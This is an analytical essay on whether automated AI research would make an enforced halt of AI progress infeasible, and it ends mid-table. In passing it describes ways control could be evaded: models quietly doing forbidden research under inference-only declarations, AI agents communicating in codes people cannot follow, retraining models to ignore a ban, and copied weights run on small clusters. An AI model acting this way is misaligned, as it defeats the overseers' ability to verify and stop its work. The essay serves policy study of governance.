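# Automated AI research as a point after which AI progress can no longer be halted

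## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. People did all of this work for most of the field's history, but Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. They judge that AI is on track to do most research and development (R&D) in the field within a few years. Some researchers who study how governments might control AI conclude that halting AI progress would then become far harder, and perhaps impossible. Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, places that argument in a wider account of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI in *The Closing Window*.

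The claim joins three statements:

- A halt can no longer work by restricting human researchers, so it has to control compute, the chips that train and run AI systems.
- AI progress becomes faster.
- AI progress becomes harder to observe.

People who make the claim often run these together, but each can be true while the other two are false.

Control over AI progress could shift from researchers to compute even if progress did not speed up. Suppose AI systems replaced every researcher at a company and worked at exactly the same pace. Forbidding the former staff to work would not stop the research. A steady pace is plausible because a loop in which AI improves AI need not accelerate. Forethought, a research organisation, explains that acceleration requires each doubling of research input to take less time than the one before. If every doubling of input yields exactly one doubling of output,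 growth continues at a steady rate. Some people also favour controlling compute for reasons unrelated to automated research. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" to guard against the dangers of very large training runs, whoever designs them.

AI progress can also speed up while people are still needed, and this appears to have happened. In November 2026, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express summarised an outside investigation of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The investigators estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, while human researchers stayed in control and used AI mostly as an assistant. Ordering those researchers to stop would presumably still have halted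 the progress.

Outsiders had a poor view of AI research even before automation. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported after an expert workshop in July 2025 that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them, so outsiders lag behind whoever does the work. A secret government laboratory staffed by human scientists would be just as hard to see into. Visibility also depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose. METR, a nonprofit that investigated Anthropic, says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details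 were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster. A law could override such a choice and put inspectors inside even a fully automated laboratory. But automation could also make research harder to follow for the companies' own staff as much as for outsiders. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* raises the prospect of AI systems that communicate mainly with one another, in code or languages that people cannot follow.

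The shift of control directly affects whether a halt can work. Speed leaves less time to organise one, and poor visibility makes it harder for each party to be confident that the others are complying.

### The basic concepts

CSET defines AI research and development as the scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. An engineer who tests whether a different set of practice problems makes a chatbot better at arithmetic is doing AI research, while a clerk who asks the chatbot to draft a letter is not. CSET applies the word "automation" to any use of AI that speeds up this research, even slightly, but the claim that progress can no longer be halted concerns the case where AI does most of the work.

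Training produces a model, and inference is running the finished model. The difference is like that between recording an album, which takes a studio, technicians and weeks of work, and playing it on a phone. According to Barnett, a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, but only a single cluster of a few chips to run.

In this comparison the weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, are the recording. People can copy them like any other file. The weights of the leading models that anyone may download take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. A musician who deleted an album's master file could not prove that nobody had kept a copy, and Barnett describes the verifiable deletion of weights as an unsolved problem. This is why he considers it much easier to prevent the training of a dangerous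 model than to prevent its use afterwards. The comparison fails on the point that matters for the claim. An album cannot produce new albums, but a model that could do AI research might find better methods through inference alone, on far fewer chips than its training took.

Compute refers both to chips and to the amount of calculation they do. Governments can control compute in a way that they cannot control ideas, because chips are physical objects and a small number of factories make virtually all of the advanced ones. Several proposals therefore rely on a training-compute threshold, a legal limit on the amount of calculation that anyone may use to train one model.

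Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed to reach a given capability. Barnett cites estimates that this compute falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A capability that takes 60 units of compute this year would take 20 next year at the low estimate and one at the high estimate. A fixed training-compute threshold therefore weakens over time, because the same amount of compute produces greater capabilities every year. With estimates so far apart, nobody can say with confidence how long a given threshold would remain effective.

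### What "halt" and "infeasible" mean

A halt here means an enforced stop to developing more capable frontier AI. Barnett's account centres on an international agreement under which states would ban training above a threshold, gather AI chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that would weaken the ban. People could keep using existing models that are not dangerous. Barnett prefers the broader word "restrain", which also covers slowing or steering AI development, and he argues that governments would need largely the same mechanisms for all of these.

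"Infeasible" can mean that a halt becomes harder, because it costs more, requires more intrusive inspection or gives less assurance. It can also mean that no set of measures would work. Barnett applies both senses to automated research. He writes that it would make restrictions on human researchers "far less effective" and restraint "far more difficult". Later he lists the companies' race to automate AI R&D among the trends that could eliminate the option of restraint if they continue, because the race may lead directly to catastrophically dangerous models and may end governments' ability to restrict research. Supporting the stronger claim also requires showing that controlling compute, the substitute for restricting researchers, would fail.

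Whether AI progress can be halted also depends on who is trying to halt it. A company can stop its own work by switching off its computers, however automated its research has become, provided that no copy of its models has left them. It cannot stop its competitors. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, observes that a slowdown would depend on competing companies and several governments agreeing to the same limits at once. A single state can enforce a ban on its own territory, but it then risks falling behind its rivals, which is why Barnett thinks that lasting restraint has to include international verification. He thinks the United States and China are the pair that could make an agreement work, since they dominate AI development and could each bring in their allies. For these two acting together, a halt would be infeasible only if they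 could not find enough of the world's chips, could not trust each other's compliance, or could not prevent the use of dangerous models that already existed. This is the most demanding sense of "infeasible", and the one that fits the idea of a point after which nobody can stop AI progress.

### From Good's machine to Barnett's window

The idea that machines might take over their own improvement goes back to the mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The argument assumes that a better designer can always find further improvements, and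 the modern dispute about acceleration is largely about that assumption.

Good drew no conclusion about stopping AI progress, and he opened his paper by declaring that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. His argument also required a more broadly capable machine than the present claim does, because a system that was good at AI research and mediocre at everything else could start the same loop of self-improvement.

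Later writers turned his argument into a question about rates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, asked how quickly intelligence increases when its products are used to make more intelligence. This process is now usually called recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) defines as an AI system's fully autonomous design and development of its own successor. Anthropic adds the condition "given enough compute", and says that the industry has not reached this stage and may never do so. This condition matters for whether AI progress can be halted, because if self-improvement needs chips, whoever controls the chips keeps some control over it.

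The link between automated AI research and halts came from people trying to design a halt. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists measures aimed at people, such as tracking the location and affiliation of key researchers and monitoring their computers. It also includes a ban on AI models accelerating AI research, to be written into the documents that prescribe how the models should behave. A year later, in *The Closing Window*, Barnett asked what could remove governments' option of restraint altogether. He identified fifteen pathways, sorted them into four groups, and rated how reversible each would be once it had happened.

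| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware governance failures | None | Inability to track existing chips; inability to track new chip production | Subversion of chip monitoring |
| Erosion of the training threshold | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and heavier use of inference | Training spread across many small sites; failure of research restrictions | None |
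| Catastrophically dangerous models | Their development; their release; the release of models that can run and copy themselves without people | None | None |
| Political feasibility | None | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Influence of AI companies; refusal of international verification; lack of deterrence |

Barnett covers automated research under other pathways rather than in a row of its own. He gives it as a reason why research restrictions would fail, and he rates that failure as difficult to reverse. It also appears under the development of dangerous models, which he rates as almost impossible to reverse. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can automate AI research well enough to produce a directly harmful successor. He also marks which pathways cause or worsen others, and three of them form a loop. The development of a dangerous model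 worsens the failure of research restrictions, which may lead to further algorithmic progress, which may in turn lead to the development of more dangerous models.

The ratings are one author's judgements of whether anyone could undo a development. A halt might still be possible after a development that nobody could undo. For example, nobody could undo the discovery of a more efficient training method, but governments could respond by lowering the threshold and monitoring smaller groups of chips, at greater expense.

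Michael Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, also argues that automated research would make a halt harder to enforce, because the authorities would find secret work much harder to catch if it needed only "someone in a garage" with the latest model. But he thinks that if AI takes people's jobs, public anger may make a pause politically easier. Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, argue mainly from speed, warning that the window for action may close once an intelligence explosion begins. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, support this view with evidence that feedback loops could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new improvements. However, someone can expect AI progress to speed up and still think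 it could be halted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but writes that people could still stop the laboratories.

Doubters dispute different parts of the claim. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, thinks that recent gains come largely from tasks whose answers a computer can check and do not show an ability to run research. The participants in the CSET workshop reached no consensus on whether progress would accelerate or level off. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Stokel-Walker that a slowdown is already "literally impossible" because competitors such as Elon Musk would never agree to one. If he is right, automating research would not be what makes progress impossible to halt. A more technical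 doubt concerns control through compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) warns that algorithmic progress at its current pace could make such control ineffective, and finds that only very tight caps on compute would slow that progress dramatically. On this view, control could weaken even while people still do the research.

Judging whether the point has come starts with what a halt must control when people do the research and when AI does, because that determines which level of automation would matter. Reaching that level can then serve as an observable sign that a halt has become infeasible, and companies' actual use of AI can be measured against it. Heavy use of AI does not by itself show that progress is accelerating or that the acceleration will reinforce itself. Those claims need separate evidence, as does any claim about how much of this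 outsiders can see. If restrictions on researchers no longer work, a halt depends on whether controlling compute still would. Barnett believes that no reliable indicator will appear before a point of no return, and a government that agrees with him has to decide when to act without one.

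## What a halt must control when people do the research and when AI does

To build a more capable model, a company needs skilled people, compute, methods from earlier research, the weights of its existing models, and money. A government can try to stop the company by cutting off any of these, though some are much easier to cut off than others.

Compute is the easiest input to cut off, since a government can count chips, move them into data centres it inspects, and cap how much computation anyone uses for training. Money is also fairly easy to cut off when a company raises it openly. A ban on funding would keep investors out of frontier research but would do little against a state that funded a secret programme from its own budget.

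Weights are harder to control. A government can forbid companies to publish them and require companies to guard them against theft. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, limits on publication face no technological obstacles, but security for weights needs significant work before real use. Ordinary research also produces many copies. Barnett points out that developers run many instances of a frontier model on different chips while they train it, and save numerous snapshots of the unfinished model.

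Methods are the hardest to take back, because they are ideas and many people at rival companies already know them. A government can at best keep new methods from spreading. US laws do this in other fields, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites several as precedents. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret by default, even if a private company produced it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets agencies forbid inventors from publishing or even using their inventions.

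That leaves people. The researchers who can push the frontier forward are few, and unlike ideas they have names, employers and home addresses.

### How a halt could work through people

If a halt capped only compute, developers could still find better methods, which would weaken a fixed cap every year. A single discovery can weaken the cap by more than a typical year of progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2, or roughly two years of progress at a threefold gain a year. They consider a ban on research "normally a bad idea" but propose one because they think only a short halt could work without it.

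Their paper contains a draft agreement written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Barnett, one of the paper's co-authors, later used as the basis for his account of a halt. The draft would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, research into training AI outside monitored data centres, and work on better AI chips and ways to manufacture them. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. An international body would sort the restricted research into a controlled class, which states would monitor, and a banned class, which they would have to prevent. States could not allow anyone to fund, host, supervise, teach or publish banned research. This would cover a company in one country that hires an employee in a second country to operate chips in a third.

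Under the draft, each state would set up an agency to get to know researchers who work near the forbidden areas, explain the limits to them and punish those who violate them. The United States and China would interview people who used to do restricted research or now work close to it, and the researcher's own state could observe to prevent misconduct. Officials would also track these people's job changes, so an engineer who moved to a robotics firm after years of improving training methods could expect questions about the new job. Auditors from the two countries would work inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI companies.

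The draft would not license individual researchers the way states license doctors. *Technical Requirements* describes a licensing system in another proposal, *A Narrow Path*, but that system is based on compute thresholds, not a person's skills. A personal licence would give prosecutors a simpler offence to prove, because working without one would be illegal whatever the work turned out to be.

All of this depends on there being few people to watch. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors whom developers listed for six models, from 168 for Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Gemini 1.5, and got 2,708. Allowing for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which do not publish enough to count, they estimated that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. They believe that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. David Luan, who headed an AI laboratory at Amazon, said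 he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large compute budget to develop a frontier model. Contributor lists are a rough guide, since they include people who played minor parts, but even a large error would leave a group small enough for governments to track. According to *Technical Requirements*, there is no technological obstacle to tracking them.

Barnett thinks that such a small population would make it hard for a government to recruit top researchers into a secret programme unnoticed. A programme of 1,000 would have to take one in five of the 5,000, and their colleagues would notice. Some recruits might also report the programme. The draft would protect them from retaliation, cancel any contract that bound them to silence, and offer asylum to them and their families. States could also make legal work attractive. The International Science and Technology Center opened in 1994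 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs, and Scher and colleagues would copy the idea for AI researchers who lose their work to a halt.

### What automation removes

These measures start to weaken long before AI can do all of the research. A secret project that would need 1,000 unaided researchers would need only 500 if AI doubled each researcher's output, and 100 if AI increased it tenfold. This holds only while the number of researchers is what limits the project, meaning that it has enough chips to run every experiment they design.

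A smaller staff is also more likely to keep a project secret. Suppose, for illustration, that each member has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others.

| Gain in productivity | Researchers required | Share of the 5,000 frontier staff | Chance that at least one reports the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 20% | Over 99.9% |
| Twofold | 500 | 10% | 99% |
| Tenfold | 100 | 2% | 63% |
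| Hundredfold | 10 | 0.2% | 10% |

A twofold gain barely helps the project hide. Most of the protection from whistleblowers disappears between a twofold and a hundredfold gain. The real decline could be steeper, because a government that needs only ten people can pick the ten it trusts most.

Researchers may already have passed a twofold gain in output. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Because writing code is only part of a researcher's job, he ran the figure through several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. The hundredfold row is still hypothetical.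 The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described a possible future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more.

An official who inferred these gains from the pace of AI progress would probably underestimate them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that overall AI progress would double only when researchers' labour went about five times as fast. One reason for the gap is that experiments take computing time however quickly people design them. If the guess is right, a company whose models were improving twice as fast could return to its old pace with a fifth of its staff, if it kept all its chips. The secret project would then need 200 researchers, rather than the 500 that the doubled pace alone might suggest.

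AI assistance may also widen the pool of possible recruits. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and that millions, perhaps tens of millions, have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. If a model supplied the expertise that people with only basic knowledge lack, a secret project could hire from outside the group that governments were interviewing.

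Once AI can do the whole job, a project no longer needs to recruit researchers. Anyone who holds the model's weights can run more copies by getting more chips. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) assumes that the number of automated researchers rises in proportion to compute, and cites a finding that the world's AI computing capacity has doubled every seven months since 2022. A project whose compute grew at that rate would go from 10,000 automated researchers to about 33,000 in a year. Lermen's figures assume that the copies also have enough compute for their experiments, so some chips must be used for experiments instead of running more copies.

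An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 is a small example of using money and chips in place of recruited researchers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company gave nine agents a problem in AI safety and let them propose hypotheses, run experiments and share their findings. They closed 97% of a performance gap in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week. The result covers only one problem, chosen by people, with a numerical score for the agents to improve. Agents may do much worse on research without such a score.

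If AI research were fully automated, most of the measures in the MIRI draft would have few people left to apply to. Copies of a model have no employment records to track, and neither the threat of prison nor the promise of asylum would influence them. Officials could still interview the few remaining people, but they might not learn much from them. Lermen estimates that 10,000 automated researchers would write roughly 10,000 times as much text as 1,000 full-time staff could read.

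The expertise would also be stored in a model's weights instead of in people's heads. A researcher who defects to a rival takes only what one person knows, but someone who copied the weights would take the equivalent of the entire research staff. The closest substitute for rules that bind researchers would be rules that bind models, such as the instruction *Technical Requirements* proposes, which tells models not to help with AI research. A developer could write that instruction today, but anyone who obtained the weights could try to train the model to ignore it. According to *Technical Requirements*, there are not even working prototypes of models that resist such retraining.

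### Why 30,000 agents are not 30,000 researchers

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to show the public how much of the company's research AI performs. Its figures might suggest that AI has almost finished replacing researchers. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports from it that in August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An agent is a running copy of a model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a code editor. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts the number of agents at over 30,000.

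That is about six times the technical staff that Scher and colleagues estimated for all the top AI companies combined. Anthropic does not publish enough for an exact comparison with its own researchers. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, puts the workforce of each frontier company in the single-digit thousands and uses 1,000 research and engineering staff as an illustration. Anthropic would have had 30 agents per person with 1,000 such staff, or six with 5,000.

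The number of copies running is a poor measure of how much each one contributed. Suppose 1,000 people with 30,000 agents get twice as much done as they would alone. The agents then add the work of 1,000 more people, so 30 agents do as much as one researcher. Splitting a task among several agents also raises the count, though the task is no bigger.

Agents also depend on people to tell them what to do. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Defining the task is a large part of a researcher's job. Early in 2026 Hyperdimensional judged that models often failed completely at coming up with interesting hypotheses and research agendas, and noted that people at a company short of chips still have to argue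 out which projects get them. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, so some of the extra agents' work only lengthens the queue for review. Mint reports that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area of research that Anthropic measured.

For now, an order that sent Anthropic's researchers home would leave the agents with nobody to set their tasks or decide which experiments get chips. The share of research that would continue without people is a better measure of how effective such an order would be than the number of agents. But a company can already run tens of thousands of copies, so if models learned to choose their own research problems, the workforce would already be in place.

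### Whether the loss matters

Restrictions on researchers may never have been workable, in which case automating research would take away little control. Some of the best evidence for this comes from people who want the restrictions. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies would most likely notice large efforts, but concede that work on a different approach to AI might involve only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. Barnett adds that researchers could move to states that refuse to cooperate. He also expects that states that bar inspectors from their military data centres might bar them from classified research too, and could then never prove that they had no secret programme.

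If 168 people could build Kimi K2, as its contributor list suggests, a secret project might not need 1,000 even before any gain in productivity. Under the assumption behind the table, a project of 168 people would have an 82% chance of producing an informant. With a tenfold gain in productivity, it would need 17 people and the chance would be about 16%.

Past attempts to control research have had mixed results. Scher and colleagues cite the American programme that brought German rocket engineers into the country after the Second World War as evidence that a state can control researchers by paying them well. The programme also shows that a state may welcome experts whom another state would prefer not to work. American arms-export rules held back the private development of cryptography, but only until 1996. However, biologists agreed in 1975 to guidelines that prohibited certain dangerous experiments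 with recombinant DNA.

The objection holds strongly for a determined government but much less for everyone else. Scher and colleagues observe that most researchers want to be law-abiding and employed. A company or private group that wanted to break a ban would need many such people to join it, and could expect some to refuse. So even a ban that a few states evaded could stop most of the research, as long as the research took many people. Automation removes the need to persuade them, and with it a real but partial control that nobody has yet tried on AI.

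A different objection is that people will still own, power and run the data centres even if AI does the research. Governments can threaten executives with prison whether their staff are human or not. They also already station inspectors permanently in private businesses they consider dangerous. The American nuclear regulator, for example, places two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. There could still be whistleblowers too. The MIRI draft would protect contractors and suppliers as well as researchers, and an electrician who wired an undeclared data centre could report it without knowing anything about AI.

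This holds for companies that operate openly in a state that wants the halt. It helps less when the state itself runs the project, because the executives are following its orders. It also helps less when someone has copied the weights onto a small cluster, because running a few chips takes no executive and hardly any operators. How much research such a cluster could do depends on how much compute the experiments take.

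Once AI models can do AI research, even a willing state that can see the data centres would have to check what existing models are doing, as well as whether new ones are being trained. The MIRI draft would let companies keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues thought this safe because, as of August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to do much to advance the creation of superintelligence just by running. They also warned that checking that an existing model is not doing forbidden research is far harder than checking that nobody is training a new one. Once models can do that research, an executive could truthfully declare that a data centre only runs finished models, while those models were looking for better ways to train the next one.

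## Choosing the level of automation that counts as the marker

An official who wants to know whether a halt can still work through researchers has to choose a level of automation as the marker, the observable sign that a halt has become infeasible. Companies, forecasters and research groups have defined at least eight levels that could serve, ranging from AI writing most of a company's code to AI building its own successor. Few of the people who wrote these definitions had a halt in mind. OpenAI, for example, wanted a goal for its own research, and forecasters wanted an event whose date they could predict.

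Levels of automation can be compared by how much of the pace of research would remain if the human researchers stopped work. If almost none would remain, an order to stop would end the research wherever people obeyed it, but if nearly all would remain, even an order that everyone obeyed would barely slow the research.

### Two ratios that are easy to confuse

Answering the question requires knowing how fast research goes with people alone, with the same people using AI, and with AI alone. Uplift is the pace of people using AI divided by the pace of people alone. The relative pace without people is the pace of AI alone divided by the pace of people using AI. Both ratios assume that the company keeps the same chips.

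Consider two cases in which people alone work at a pace of 1 and AI doubles that to 2, so uplift is 2 in both. If AI alone would manage a pace of 0.1, only 5% of the combined pace (0.1 ÷ 2) would remain without people. If AI alone would manage 1.8, 90% (1.8 ÷ 2) would remain. Models would improve equally fast in both cases, so nobody could tell them apart from the speed of progress. These numbers and the third case in the table are illustrative.

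| Case | People alone | People with AI | AI alone | Uplift | Pace without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful tool | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 2 | 5% |
| Near-replacement | 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 2 | 90% |
| Very powerful tool | 1 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 5% |

With the very powerful tool, sending the researchers home would cut progress by 95%. But AI has made the research 20 times faster, so the remaining 5% equals the researchers' pace without AI. Multiplying the speedup from AI by the share of progress that remains without the researchers gives the pace of AI alone compared with people alone, which is 0.1, 1.8 and 1 in the three cases. An official needs both ratios, because a small share of a very fast pace can still be a lot of progress.

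Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, defines three milestones on this scale in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. "Adequacy" is the first point at which AI can make any progress without people. "Parity" comes when losing the AI would slow progress more than losing all the people. "Supremacy" comes when removing the people would speed up progress. Chess has reached a similar point, since computers alone now beat teams of people and computers on the same budget.

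People without AI work at a pace of 1, so parity arrives when AI without people also reaches 1. At an uplift of 2, AI alone would then sustain half the current pace. At an uplift of 20, it would need to sustain only 5%, so the very powerful tool is at parity even though its users could stop 95% of the research by stopping work.

Cotra illustrates the starting point with farming. Without machines, yields would probably fall by well over 90%, but without people they would fall by 100%, because tractors do not plough fields by themselves. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive. So a company that could not do without its AI agents might still depend entirely on its researchers.

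The result also depends on how long one waits. Cotra thinks that if agents replaced everyone at an AI company today, they would probably get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. They might look quite capable for the first few days, while they were still working through tasks that people had given them. Any estimate of the pace without people therefore needs a stated period, and for a halt the relevant period is months or years.

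### Levels at which people still give the instructions

"AI writes most of the code" is the weakest candidate, because a person still decides what the code is for. The share also depends on which code counts. In May 2026, Anthropic could attribute more than 80% of the lines merged into its production code to Claude. Its leaders have publicly given a figure of 90% or more, which also covers scripts and experimental code.

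Even if AI wrote every line of code, research could still stop without people. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Builds AI*, their account of the CSET workshop, that some observers compare the use of AI in research to the move from machine code to modern programming languages. Compilers, which translate those languages into machine code, have long written nearly all of it, but no laboratory could run on compilers alone.

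OpenAI's "automated research intern" carries out whole research tasks that people define, rather than only writing code. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people still set the priorities, choose which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. If people stopped making these decisions, the intern would finish its tasks and wait for new ones.

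OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is harder to place. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI says that the system would work under human supervision. If the research depends on the supervisors' corrections, it would slow down without them, but if they are there only to check that the system behaves safely, it would continue without that check.

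The same uncertainty affects the level at which AI "leads" most of a company's projects. Anthropic took this term from a scale in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5:

| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Adds nothing |
| 1 | Helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text |
| 2 | Assists, speeding up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
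| 3 | Collaborates, doing large chunks under close human direction |
| 4 | Leads, completing most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Works autonomously from start to finish, with little or no human involvement |

At level 4, a person still has to request the work. Mint reports that level 5, as Anthropic applies it, would require an AI system to identify a problem, decide how to address it, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without people. So at level 4, AI could lead every project at a company and the research could still stop soon after the last request. But a request can be a single sentence, so one person could direct work that used to occupy a whole department, and a secret project would need far fewer recruits. Reaching level 4 on "most projects" would therefore weaken the monitoring of researchers well before an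 order to stop became ineffective.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a milestone called the automated coder, an AI system that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. Unlike the share of code that AI writes, this milestone depends on whether a company could do without certain people, but it covers only programmers. The company may still need researchers to choose the experiments and interpret the results. Epoch AI points out that *AI 2027* itself placed a similar milestone, the "superhuman coder", before the automation of AI research.

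### A doubling of the pace and the companies' thresholds

A doubling of the pace of progress describes speed and not who does the work, though it sounds stronger than any of these. It can also mean two things. The first is uplift, which compares people who have AI with the same people without it. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic used this comparison in its August 2026 risk report, which said the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. The second meaning compares the present with the past. A company can double its pace in that sense by buying more chips or hiring more people, even if AI contributes nothing. The outside investigators' estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate is a comparison with the past.

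Under the first meaning, a doubling sets uplift at 2 but doesn't determine how fast research would go without people. An AI that is a useful tool and one that could nearly replace researchers would therefore both qualify.

The companies' own thresholds consider both the speed of AI progress and the replacement of people. They appear in safety frameworks, where a company names the capabilities that would require it to add safeguards. In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research in two. The lower one is the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work. The higher one is the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", where effective scaling means the combined growth in training compute and algorithmic progress.

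An AI system could cross the lower threshold and still depend on senior staff to decide what entry-level work to do. Research might then continue at the same pace if only the junior researchers left, but stop if everyone did. The higher threshold concerns speed, so a company could cross it while its senior researchers were still indispensable.

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 considered the danger of a model automating research in any field. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company argued that this risk was very low because its model could not easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. This is reasonable, since a model that cannot do junior work probably cannot do all the work. However, a model that could replace the junior staff might still fail at the rest.

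OpenAI's framework of April 2025 also has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches the lower one if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Because an assistant depends on the researcher it helps, progress without people could be close to zero at this level. The higher level is fully automated AI research, and OpenAI would accept either of two signs of it: an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company could reach that speed with people still making all the important choices. Treating the two signs alike may be sensible for OpenAI's purpose, which is deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards, but an official deciding whether restrictions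 on researchers would still work would need to know which sign had appeared.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework separates the two ideas. One level covers AI whose use has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. The other covers AI that could fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. The second level comes close to describing how much research capacity would remain without people, but the cost condition makes it strict. An AI system that did the work at ten times the cost of the human team would not qualify, even though a government that feared losing its researchers might well pay that much.

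### Levels at which AI replaces the researchers

Forethought researchers Eth and Davidson define full automation as the point at which AI systems can do every task in AI research, from formulating the questions to refining the finished model, and can replace any remote R&D worker at a leading AI company. The definition excludes people who have to be physically present, such as technicians who replace chips. If the researchers stopped working, AI progress would continue at nearly the same pace, but it would still depend on people who build and maintain the hardware.

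In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra counts AI research as fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. She calls the figure "pretty arbitrary", but hers is the only one of these definitions that gives a number for how much progress would continue without the staff.

Toner and colleagues use "full automation" to mean that AI systems are driving the entire research process. Their definition describes what is happening inside a company, while Forethought's and Cotra's describe what AI could do if people left. A company might keep researchers in charge after it had stopped needing them, out of caution or because a law required it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) mentions mandatory minimum levels of human involvement as something policymakers may have to consider. Such a law could keep people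 in the process without preserving the option of halting it by getting them to stop work, because anyone who ignored the law could carry on without them. For a halt, what AI could do alone matters more than what companies currently let it do.

At the strongest level, AI builds its own successor with no human involvement. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described this as each new version of Claude coming from the version before it. Progress would continue at full speed without researchers. Anthropic expects that it would then depend entirely on the supply of compute and how quickly AI found ways to use it more efficiently. This level is a certain marker but a late one, because an official who waited for it would learn that restrictions on researchers no longer worked only after AI had replaced all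 of them.

Only some of these levels, then, bear directly on control through researchers.

| Level | Pace that would remain without researchers | What reaching it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes most code | Could be zero | Research may be faster |
| OpenAI's research intern | Close to zero after current tasks end | Research may be faster and need fewer staff |
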